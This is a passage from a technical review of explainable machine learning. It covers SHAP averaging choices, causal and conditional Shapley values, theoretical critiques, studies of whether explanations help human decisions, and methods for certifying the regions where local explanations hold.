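| Tree that splits on x₂ first | −1.5 | −0.9 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| Tree that uses only x₁ | −2.4 | 0 | −1.8 | −0.6 |

With marginal averaging, even the sign of x₂'s SHAP value depends on the model's outputs for impossible inputs. Conditional averaging never uses those inputs, so it gives the same SHAP values for all three models, but it also gives x₂ a nonzero value in a model that ignores it.

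### Problems with both

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22 and point out that a dishonest developer can exploit marginal averaging. Another group had built models that discriminated illegally on realistic cases but not on the unrealistic combinations of feature values that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

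Their main objection to conditional averaging is that someone has to decide which features count as players. Suppose the lender's data include a second column that is an exact copy of the debt column. With conditional averaging, the loan applicant's values then change as follows:

| | Job | Debt | Copy of debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | +6.5 | −3.5 | | +3 |
| With the copy | +5.7 | −1.3 | −1.3 | +3 |

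The copy adds no information and no score has changed, but the job's attribution has fallen by almost a point, and the two debt columns together now count for −2.7 instead of −3.5. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a sensitive feature with a perfectly correlated stand-in. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model would report different numbers for the sensitive feature if only one auditor listed the stand-in separately.

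### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right kind of averaging depends on the purpose. Marginal averaging (which they call interventional) suits someone who wants to know how a particular model behaves, while conditional averaging (which they call observational) suits someone who wants to use the model to learn about the world.

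For the first purpose, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a lending website. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and then set the top ones to their average values, one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because the marginal SHAP value of a feature in a linear model is exactly the change in the model's sum when that feature is set to its average, before the regression converts the sum into a probability. The test is still relevant in practice, because an applicant gains nothing by changing a feature the model ignores.

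For the second purpose, they used gene activity measurements from patients with leukaemia. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values also gave credit to genes that the regression had dropped in favour of a correlated one. This is useful to a biologist choosing which genes to test next.

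When Chen and colleagues used an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, marginal SHAP values also spread the credit over those features. Someone who wants to learn about the world may therefore do better to change the model than the method of explanation.

They also explained a model that predicted deaths within five years for 25,535 people in an American health survey. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. Conditional averaging still gave body mass index a clear share of the credit. This could help detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a feature its developers deliberately left out, such as ethnicity, although Chen and colleagues note that simpler checks of correlation can also do this.

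### Causal Shapley values

Conditional averaging treats correlations the same way whatever their cause. In the loan example, jobs and debts might go together because people with jobs find it easier to borrow, because people with debts look for work, or because older people are more likely to have both. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) ask what would happen to the absent features if someone set the known ones to their values. This would change the distribution of any absent features that are consequences of the known ones, while the rest would keep their usual distribution.

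If jobs lead to debts, giving everyone a job would raise the share with debts to 80%, so the coalition with only a job is worth 36, as in conditional averaging. Giving everyone a debt would not change who has a job, so the coalition with only a debt is worth 20, as in marginal averaging. The other causal stories combine the same numbers differently:

| Why jobs and debts go together | Value of job alone | Value of debt alone | SHAP value of job | SHAP value of debt |
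|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lead to debts | 36 | 20 | +9.5 | −6.5 |
| Debts lead to jobs | 45 | 26 | +11 | −8 |
| A third factor leads to both | 45 | 20 | +14 | −11 |

The method can also separate direct effects from indirect ones. If jobs lead to debts, the job's +9.5 consists of a direct effect of +14, equal to its marginal value, and an indirect effect of −4.5 through debts. Marginal averaging includes only direct effects.

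Heskes and colleagues illustrate why someone might want the indirect part. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. Marginal averaging gives the same explanation for two 13 °C days, one in autumn and one in winter. But 13 °C is cool for autumn and warm for winter, and a person explaining the number of rentals would probably mention that. Causal Shapley values give the season credit for its effect on temperature.

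A related method, asymmetric Shapley values, counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If jobs lead to debts, the job always comes first and gets 36 − 27 = +9, leaving −6 for the debt. The method gives up Shapley's symmetry axiom. Rozenfeld gets the same result in the two-feature example more simply, by comparing each case only with others that have the same value of the causing feature and then giving that feature the remaining difference.

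Rozenfeld tried this on about 680,000 French car insurance records. Drivers start with a score of 100, which falls towards 50 over years without accidents, so very young drivers with a score near 50 are rare. The standard method still combined young ages with scores near 50. It gave those scores the same SHAP value at every age, while the comparison within age groups gave values that depended strongly on age.

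All of these methods require causal knowledge that is not in the data. A lender who does not know why jobs and debts are correlated has no basis for choosing between +9.5 and +14.

### Estimating conditional averages with a pretrained model

Conditional averaging can also be slow, because each coalition needs its own estimate. One approach trains a separate model for each coalition. For the coalition "job", that model predicts the lender's score from the job alone. With 14 features there are 16,384 coalitions, and training a good model for each can take weeks.

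Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid the repeated training by using TabPFN, a neural network that its developers had already trained on more than 100 million artificial data tables. TabPFN takes a new table as part of its input and predicts the missing column without further training, much as a language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

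They compared TabPFN with earlier methods on five real data sets. The true conditional averages are unknown for real data, so they measured how far, on average, each coalition's estimate was from the model's prediction. Lower scores are better. On measurements of abalone (a shellfish), whose features have an average correlation of 0.89, TabPFN scored 1.14, the best earlier method scored 1.17, and assuming independence scored 8.68. When they included the animals' sex as a feature, TabPFN took about 4 minutes and the best earlier method about 12 hours, though on different hardware.

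TabPFN was best on three of the five data sets, including a near tie on one about diabetes. It did worse when the model being explained was built from decision trees, whose predictions jump instead of changing smoothly. On data about wine, the best version of TabPFN scored 0.129 (lower is better), against 0.071 for a random forest. The paper describes TabPFN's losses as marginal, but this one is large, and 0.129 is not far below the 0.145 scored by assuming independence. On census data with 14 features, TabPFN was only slightly behind (0.029 against 0.026) and took three days instead of 35. Conditional values are therefore now much faster to compute for small tables, but three days is still a long time for 14 features.

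### When an irrelevant feature gets the largest value

Choosing the right kind of averaging does not settle every objection. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, criticise SHAP using examples in which all features are independent, so marginal and conditional averaging agree. Their definition of relevance has three parts:

- A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are.
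- A sufficient set is irreducible if it stops being sufficient when any feature is removed.
- A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

A sufficient set is like an anchor with a precision of 100%. For an applicant refused because of a debt, the debt alone is sufficient, so the job is irrelevant to the refusal.

Their follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), includes a function of four yes/no features. It returns 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 1, the output is 0 because x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1. Fixing those three features guarantees this output, and no other irreducible set does, so x₄ is irrelevant by the definition above.

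To find the SHAP value of x₄, suppose all 16 inputs are equally likely. The output is 1 for three of them, so its average is 3/16. If x₄ is unknown, it is 1 only half the time, so learning that it is 1 doubles the average output of any coalition:

| How many of x₁, x₂, x₃ are known to be 1 | Average output, x₄ unknown | Average output, x₄ = 1 | What x₄ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
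| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, x₄ is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, so its SHAP value is the average of the last column, +0.17. The values must add up to 0 − 0.1875, which leaves −0.12 for each of the other three features, so x₄ has the largest value even though it is the only irrelevant feature.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four up. In other examples, a relevant feature has a SHAP value of zero. The proofs do not show how common the problem is among models that people train in practice.

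Both sides accept the numbers but disagree about what "important" should mean. Changing x₄ would not affect this output, but it would affect the output for any input with exactly two of the other features equal to 1. SHAP averages over such inputs, while the definition of relevance holds the explained case's sufficient features fixed. A defender of SHAP can reply that the definition is too strict, because it counts a feature as irrelevant even if it matters for almost every other input. The reply is fair, but anyone who makes it concedes that a large SHAP value need not mean that a feature mattered for the case being explained.

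Another response is to keep Shapley's formula and change the value function. If a coalition is worth 1 when it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise, x₁, x₂ and x₃ each get a third and x₄ gets nothing. In their earlier paper, Huang and Marques-Silva proposed a different replacement, a score based on a list of all the irreducible sets. It also gives irrelevant features zero, but the list is hard to compute for complicated models. They argue that any Shapley value that respects relevance is unlikely to have a fast general algorithm, even for some fairly simple classifiers.

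### A simulation by Bank of England staff

In June 2026, two Bank of England staff members, Cickovic and Serafino, published *Explainability in machine learning*, which uses a simulation to show how correlation affects feature rankings. They generated two data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one data set and mostly weakly correlated in the other, with a median correlation of about 0.2 (ignoring signs), which they consider typical of credit and economic data. The outcome was always a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

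They fitted linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and neural network models. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much accuracy drops. They repeated this 500 times and compared each ranking with the true weights, using a rank correlation for the top ten features.

Every method recovered the true order almost perfectly when the features were independent. When they were correlated, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. One of the three most important features often dropped far down the list or out of the top ten.

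These results are a serious warning for anyone who uses such rankings to learn what drives defaults or prices. But Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the process that generated the data, not with the fitted models. If a random forest relies on a correlated stand-in for the true cause, an explanation that ranks the stand-in first describes the forest correctly, even though it is wrong about the process. The simulation therefore can't show whether a wrong ranking arose because the model learned the wrong weights or because the explanation misdescribed the model. For the linear regressions, also comparing the rankings with the fitted coefficients would have helped considerably to distinguish these two errors.

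Cickovic and Serafino consider conditional and causal versions of SHAP too demanding and fragile for routine use. They suggest sorting correlated features into groups, such as credit behaviour or demographics, and explaining the groups. This would help with problems like the duplicated debt column, but someone still has to choose the groups, which can be a research project in itself when many features are correlated.

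### Why equally good models rank features differently

Even a perfectly faithful ranking can change when a developer retrains the model. Suppose an outcome depends equally on two features, x₁ and x₂, which have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9. The true formula is 2x₁ + 2x₂, but training on limited data might produce either of these:

Model A: 3x₁ + x₂

Model B: x₁ + 3x₂

The two models are equally accurate, and both predict almost as well as the true formula because x₁ and x₂ usually have similar values. Model A relies mostly on x₁ and model B mostly on x₂, so a faithful explanation must rank the features differently for each.

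Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem in May 2026. They consider rankings of features by overall importance, such as mean absolute SHAP values, and three properties that people might want:

- Faithful: if a model gives x₁ more importance than x₂, the ranking puts x₁ higher.
- Stable: the ranking stays the same when the model is retrained.
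- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions that add up to the prediction.)

They prove that no ranking can have all three if some equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. The proof takes four steps:

1. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. Suppose it is x₁.
2. A stable ranking must then put x₁ first for model B as well.
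3. Model B gives x₂ more importance, so a ranking faithful to model B must put x₂ first.
4. The ranking cannot do both, so no such ranking exists. The same argument works if it puts x₂ first.

The proof is simple and has been checked by computer in the formal language Lean. It applies only if training produces models like A and B. Caraker and colleagues argue that this happens whenever two correlated features play the same role in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. Each feature should then rank first in half of all training runs, so two runs should disagree about the order half the time. For one pair of features in a standard breast cancer data set, runs disagreed 48% of the time. In a survey of 77 public data sets, they found unstable rankings in 68%. If one feature is clearly more useful than the other, however, the order can stay the same after retraining even though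 the features are correlated.

The gap in importance between the two features depends on the kind of model. In gradient boosting, the first tree may happen to split on x₁. This removes most of the signal that the features share, so splitting on x₂ is less useful in later trees. In theory the first feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as the second, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9 that is 5.3 times, but in the paper's experiments the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. A lasso regression may drop one feature altogether. A random forest trains its trees separately, so the two features get nearly equal importance and their ranking means little.

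Conditional averaging narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. If the features are normally distributed and both are one unit above average, marginal averaging gives +3 and +1 for model A, while conditional averaging gives +2.1 and +1.9. Model B gives the same numbers with the features swapped, so the two models still rank the features in opposite orders.

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which gives up completeness. It trains many models that differ only in their random starting point, computes the SHAP importance of each feature in each model, and averages the results. Features with the same role then have nearly equal averages, and the method reports a tie if the difference between them is small compared with its variation across models. They recommend at least 25 models, which is about how many it takes to reliably detect a real difference one third as large as its typical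 variation between models. Detecting a difference half that size takes four times as many.

The averaged ranking describes what the training procedure tends to learn. For models A and B, it correctly gives the two features equal importance. But a lender scores applicants with one model. If that is model A, an applicant's score depends three times as much on x₁ as on x₂, which the average doesn't show.

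## Whether explanations help people decide, from 2020

An explanation can be correct without being useful to its reader. In the husky study, LIME helped students notice a flaw in a classifier, but people who see explanations in their jobs usually have to decide individual cases, such as whether to grant a loan or block a payment. Since about 2020, several large experiments have tested whether explanations improve such decisions.

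These experiments measure four different outcomes. For a loan officer who uses the loan model, they would be:

- Predicting the model: the officer can tell what score an applicant will get.
- Deciding correctly: the officer lends to people who will repay and refuses those who won't.
- Knowing when to distrust the model: the officer overrules it when it is wrong and follows it when it is right.
- Feeling confident: the officer is surer of the decision.

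An officer who has memorised the formula can predict every score without knowing whether any applicant will repay. An officer who trusts the model less will catch more of its errors but also reject more of its good advice. A chart showing +12.5 for the job and −12.5 for the debt may make the officer more confident in a score of 30 without making the score more likely to be right.

### Data scientists and SHAP plots

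In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how well people who build models read explanations. They watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP on a boosted-tree model. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so its plots show the model itself.

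The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless treatment of missing values might. This produced a spike in the predictions at 38, and four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were three names for the same category. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

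In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in a local plot measured, and 1.9% could do so for a global plot. For about half of the participants, the researchers had rearranged the feature names in the plots so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others, but they rated the explanations about as reasonable and the model about as ready for use.

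Participants read the additive model's plots more accurately than the SHAP plots. Those with more machine learning experience read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference among 23 data scientists. Novices used such tools out of curiosity, while experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency.

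### Showing people the whole model

If people misread explanations of complicated models, a simple model they can see in full might serve them better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a linear regression with either two features or eight. Some participants saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions, which were the same in every version. The coefficients describe the model exactly, so an unfaithful explanation cannot be the cause of any poor results.

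Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its advice more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to follow it. In the first experiment they reported slightly more confidence in the model (0.25 points on a five-point scale), but this difference did not reappear in the second.

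Seeing the coefficients even made one kind of error harder to correct. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. All participants could see the number of rooms, but those who also saw the coefficients corrected the price less.

The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimates before they saw the model, and the coefficients no longer made the error harder to correct. In the fourth, a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms had much the same effect. Both results are consistent with distraction, but the third experiment also changed which earlier estimate people could see when they gave their final answer.

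### Can people and AI together beat either alone?

Many earlier studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models in those studies were usually much more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87% of the time. In such a task, anything that makes people follow the model more will improve their accuracy, but using the model alone would be more accurate still.

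Bansal and colleagues, including LIME's lead author, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, therefore chose tasks that people and the model did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, one version used LIME to highlight the words that had influenced the model, and in another, one of the researchers chose the passages to highlight. The control group saw the model's answer and confidence but no explanation.

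On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. With the model's help, people reached 89% without explanations and 88% with LIME's highlights for the predicted answer. Explanations made no significant difference on this task or the other two, and the researcher's highlights did not significantly improve on LIME's.

For beer reviews and law questions, explaining only the model's chosen answer raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. Following a model when it is wrong is called overreliance. These effects can easily cancel out, so that overall accuracy hardly changes even though people have become much worse at catching the model's mistakes. For example, if a model is right in 84% of cases, a gain of 2 percentage points on those cases adds 1.7 points to overall accuracy, and a loss of 10 points on the other 16%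 subtracts 1.6.

The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the model got wrong, so participants may have learned from its obvious errors to rely on it less.

### An audit of eight kinds of SHAP value

The most detailed test of SHAP itself is *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, April 2026), which compared eight versions of SHAP values that differ in how they fill in missing features. Five of the seven authors work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, and the other two are at the University of Porto.

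The study used five data sets, covering risks in pregnancy, two kinds of credit, income, and card payments from a real fraud-detection system. For each, the researchers trained a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model. The 37 participants reviewed 3,735 cases in total, about 100 each. They saw the model's score and the values of all the features. Except in the control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest SHAP values with short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". For each case they decided "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

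The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a reviewer who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 of being right. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. The table compares accuracy and confidence with the control condition, and clarity with the average for all explanations.

| How missing features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
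|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the feature's range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal averaging | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal averaging, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional averaging | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Background cases with scores in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

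None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Reviewers were more confident with all eight versions than in the control condition, but the standard errors suggest that the rise was statistically significant for only four: average values, conditional averaging, altered cases and background cases in a chosen range. An odds ratio of 1.58 is a sizeable effect. It would raise the share of cases in which reviewers felt strongly confident from, for example, 40% to about 51%.

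Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may encourage people to rely on a model without helping them decide. The warning is reasonable for conditional averaging but has much weaker support for marginal averaging, the usual default, which had little effect on confidence. Even where confidence rose, reviewers did not necessarily accept more of the model's mistakes. They were wrong much more often when the model's score was wrong, perhaps because they followed the model or because the same cases were hard for both.

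The study also cannot show that explanations have no effect on accuracy. The version with the highest estimate, 1.19, has a standard error of 0.23, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. For a reviewer who is right 80% of the time without help, that means an accuracy between 76% and 87% with the explanation, and a bank would care about a change to either figure.

### Quality scores and what reviewers thought

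Researchers often judge explanations by scores that need no human participants, like the deletion and insertion tests for heat maps. The audit checked whether several such scores predicted reviewers' ratings of clarity and confidence, after allowing for the difficulty of each case. None was positively associated with either rating. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although they are supposed to be easier to read.

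The version that used background cases with scores in a chosen range shows the mismatch best. It ranked first on the insertion test, on concentrating credit in a few features, and on giving different explanations for cases on opposite sides of the decision boundary, but reviewers found it confusing. The version they found clearest, with an odds ratio of 1.52, sampled each missing feature separately and so ignored all correlations, which critics of marginal averaging consider a serious fault.

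The quality scores can still be useful, because a deletion test checks whether an explanation describes the model, and a true description can be confusing. Part of the mismatch may also come from the display, since reviewers always saw four bars, while the measure of concentration covered all the features, up to 54 in the fraud data. The comparison was with clarity and confidence, so it does not show whether any score predicts better decisions.

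The reviewers also saw estimates rather than exact SHAP values, because the researchers trained neural networks to produce explanations within milliseconds. The researchers describe these estimates as close to those from long runs of Kernel SHAP, but the agreement varied between versions. The feature with the largest value matched in 80–90% of cases for six versions, but only 63% for conditional averaging and 53% for altered cases. These two versions raised confidence the most, so reviewers may have gained confidence from explanations that often put the wrong feature first.

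Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and they were no more accurate than the rest. Nearly half of the participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as high, so inexperience was probably not the only reason confidence rose. But the study did not follow anyone over months of daily use, when analysts might learn which explanations to ignore.

### A gain in spotting fake reviews

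Some experiments have found that explanations improve decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, alongside Bansal and colleagues' data on beer and book reviews. The figures show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when people also received an explanation:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
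|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | LIME heat map of words | +10 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 |
| Beer and book reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | −2 to +1 |

Ten points is a large gain, but random highlights produced most of it, and the confidence intervals for the random and LIME highlights overlap. The content of LIME's explanation may therefore have added only about 3 points, or possibly nothing. The rest probably arose because highlights of any kind make a model's advice more persuasive, which helps people when they are close to guessing and the model is usually right.

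### Persuading people to change their minds

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, measured persuasion directly by comparing people's choices before and after they saw an AI's suggestion. The 283 participants each predicted whether 15 university students would drop out. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw the importance of each feature as highlighting, a bar chart or written text.

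Participants switched to the AI's answer 43% of the time when it disagreed with their first choice. The odds of switching were 4.9 times as high with a bar chart as with no explanation (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 21), and 6.5 times as high with text (2.0 to 22). These estimates are very uncertain. The researchers collected the chart and text data in a later round, with a different AI system, so some of the difference may come from the change of system.

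A useful explanation should make people switch more when the AI is right and less when it is wrong. Across all conditions, people switched in 48% of cases when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Among participants with no experience of AI who read text explanations, the figures were nearly equal, at 77% and 73%. Participants with experience of AI who read text explanations switched in 51% and 37% of cases, a gap no wider than the overall one. No format clearly helped people tell good advice from bad.

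Many participants hardly read the explanations. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to test whether people were paying attention, and 87% of those who saw it did not follow it. In that case the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first choice, and people generally spent about half as long on suggestions that matched their own choice. An explanation is therefore unlikely to help people notice an error they share with the AI.

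Even so, accuracy rose from 65.5% for first choices to 72.3% for final ones, just below the AI's 73%. Asking people to decide first, as in the third apartment experiment, may protect them from bad advice, but it could also make them ignore good advice. The longer participants spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to change it.

### New information that people can check

Guo and colleagues offer an account of why the tasks differ. An explanation is calculated from the input and the prediction, so they prove that it cannot improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both and knows how they relate to the outcome. It can help only people who have missed something in the input. Its possible benefit is

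(best accuracy from a person's own decision and the explanation) − (best accuracy from the person's own decision alone)

Suppose a loan officer already refuses everyone with a debt. An explanation showing that the model relied on the applicant's debt adds nothing to that decision, even if it describes the model accurately. The same explanation could be valuable if the officer had overlooked the debt.

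For fake hotel reviews, this quantity was substantial, because people's unaided judgements contained little information about which reviews were fake. For beer and book reviews it was close to zero for nearly all the explanations, because people can already tell whether a review is positive. Researchers could estimate it before an experiment by asking a small group to decide without explanations. A high value does not guarantee a benefit, because people may not be able to use the information.

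Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely help unless they let people verify the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues disagree, because a signal can be useful without proving an answer right or wrong. For instance, a warning that the model is often unreliable on a certain kind of case can prompt people to use their own knowledge. This is a fair objection to a strict rule, but checking still matters in practice, because people who can't check an explanation have little basis for rejecting it when the model is wrong.

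Most SHAP charts are hard to check and tell reviewers little they don't already know. A reviewer who reads "Age value of 70 is high" can confirm the customer's age, which was already on the screen, but cannot tell from the sentence whether that age makes fraud more likely. A note that someone used the same card in two distant cities within ten minutes would be easier to check and might tell the reviewer something new. The pattern also fits a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited by Guo and colleagues, which found that adding explanations did not significantly improve AI-assisted decisions.

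Explanations are more likely to help when the question is about the model, because the input alone does not show how the model uses it. In the husky study, for example, once LIME had highlighted the snow, students could check for it in the photographs.

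## How far from the explained case an explanation holds, from 2022

A loan officer who has read an explanation of one applicant's score may apply it to the next applicant, and the first applicant may use it to decide what to change. Both assume that the explanation holds for a case other than the one it explains. Most of the methods so far do not indicate how different that case can be before the explanation stops holding.

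### One approximation, many neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods all do the same thing. Each finds the linear model that best matches the complicated model over some set of inputs, its neighbourhood. The methods differ in which inputs they use, and in whether the linear model has to match the predictions or the slopes. Five of them are:

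| Method | Inputs used | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The case with vanishingly small random changes | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The case with random noise added | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Points on the line from the baseline to the case | Slopes |
| LIME | Versions with parts removed, weighted by closeness | Predictions |
| Kernel SHAP | Versions with features removed, with Shapley's weights | Predictions |

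Some popular methods, including Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, don't fit this description.

The methods disagree because each gives the best linear description of the model over a different set of inputs. For the loan applicant, the gradient is 20 for the job and −30 for the debt, while LIME with equal weights gives 30 and −20. Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation before specifying a neighbourhood. They also suggest a basic check that a method can recover the model it explains when that model is linear.

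A no-free-lunch theorem limits how widely a linear explanation can hold. Suppose every linear model differs from the explained model by at least some amount d on at least one input. Then any linear explanation, however accurate in one neighbourhood, is wrong by at least d in another. The proof picks an input where the explanation is that wrong and builds a neighbourhood containing it.

In the loan model, d is 5 points. The best linear model, 25 + 30a − 20b, is wrong by 5 points for all four kinds of applicant. Extending the gradient from the applicant with a job and a debt gives 40 + 20a − 30b, which is right for three of the four kinds but 20 points too high for an applicant with neither. The theorem guarantees that such a case exists, but not how near it is to the explained case.

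### The error of a straight line

For a gradient, the distance depends on how quickly the slope changes. Suppose the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. A bound on the error then takes three steps:

1. At distance t from the case, the model's slope differs from the explained slope by at most L × t.
2. The line's error at distance r is the accumulated effect of these differences between 0 and r.
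3. That error is at most ∫₀ʳ L t dt = L r² / 2.

If the user can tolerate an error of ε, the line is therefore safe up to a distance of √(2ε/L), so quadrupling the tolerance only doubles the distance. With L = 8 and a tolerance of 0.01, the distance is √0.0025 = 0.05. The function 4x² reaches this limit exactly. Its slope at x = 0 is zero, so the explanation there is a flat line, and at x = 0.05 the function has risen by 0.01.

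If the loan model's features can take any value between 0 and 1, the interaction makes its L 20. A tolerance of 1 point then gives a radius of about 0.32, which doesn't reach any other real applicant. But the radius has to allow for the worst direction. Changing only the job or only the debt causes no error at any distance, because the line is wrong only when both change.

The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x), which SmoothGrad handles well, has an L of 10,000. With the same tolerance of 0.01, its radius is about 0.0014. Faster waves of the same height would shrink the radius further, although the graph would still look like a straight line. Without a bound on L, there is no guaranteed radius. Many neural networks have no finite L because they consist of linear pieces that meet at edges where the slope jumps, so the region has to be measured for these models.

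### Boxes in which a surrogate matches the model

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, start from an existing surrogate model and look for a box around the explained case in which the surrogate's predictions stay within a chosen tolerance of the original model's. The box has a lower and an upper limit for each feature, such as an age between 30 and 45 and an income between $40,000 and $60,000. An anchor can describe the same kind of box, but it covers only the original model's decision, not how closely a surrogate matches that model.

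The program builds the box gradually, because random points spread over all the features at once would leave large gaps:

1. Find an interval for each feature on its own, with the others fixed at the case's values.
2. Combine the features into larger and larger groups, adding one at a time and staying within the limits already found.
3. At each stage, sample points and check whether the surrogate matches the model at each one. Then search for a box around the case that contains as many matching points as possible and no others.
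4. Test the box on fresh random points. If any of them fails, add it to the known failures and search again.

The result is a statistical guarantee that, with 99% confidence, the surrogate matches the model in at least 99% of the box's volume. If the surrogate failed to match the model in more than 1% of the box, the chance of 459 random points all passing would be below 1%, so a single test would need 459 points. The program runs many tests, so it makes each one stricter.

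Havasi and colleagues prove that finding the largest possible box requires on the order of 155 million checks in the worst case with 30 features. Their approximate method averaged between 13,000 and 245,000 checks per explanation on random forests trained on five data sets with 4 to 30 features.

For a linear surrogate on diabetes data with ten features, the boxes typically had about 20,000 times the volume of those found by a simpler method, which expands a small box step by step. In ten dimensions, that corresponds to sides about 2.7 times as long. On artificial data with ten features, the boxes contained 53% of the cluster of points around the explained case, compared with 14% for the simpler method and 0.5% for a sphere.

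The boxes can also expose a misleading explanation. The researchers compared surrogates that gave an important feature zero weight with two models, one that ignored the feature and one that used it. The box was much wider along that feature for the model that ignored it.

The guarantee has two weaknesses. It concerns the box's volume, so the bad 1% could contain many of the real cases. The experiments also accepted a surrogate's prediction if it gave the same class as the model, or if the two differed by less than 10% in confidence, so a surrogate can pass that test throughout a box and still have misleading coefficients.

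### Certifying a region by running the model

In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for a simpler region, a cube centred on the case. Their program runs the model at random points in a cube and compares the results with the explanation. If the explanation is accurate enough at every point, the program tries a wider cube. If the explanation fails at any point, the program tries a width between that of this cube and that of the last one that passed. It samples only the part of each cube that it has not already certified, and after ten rounds it returns the widest cube that passed.

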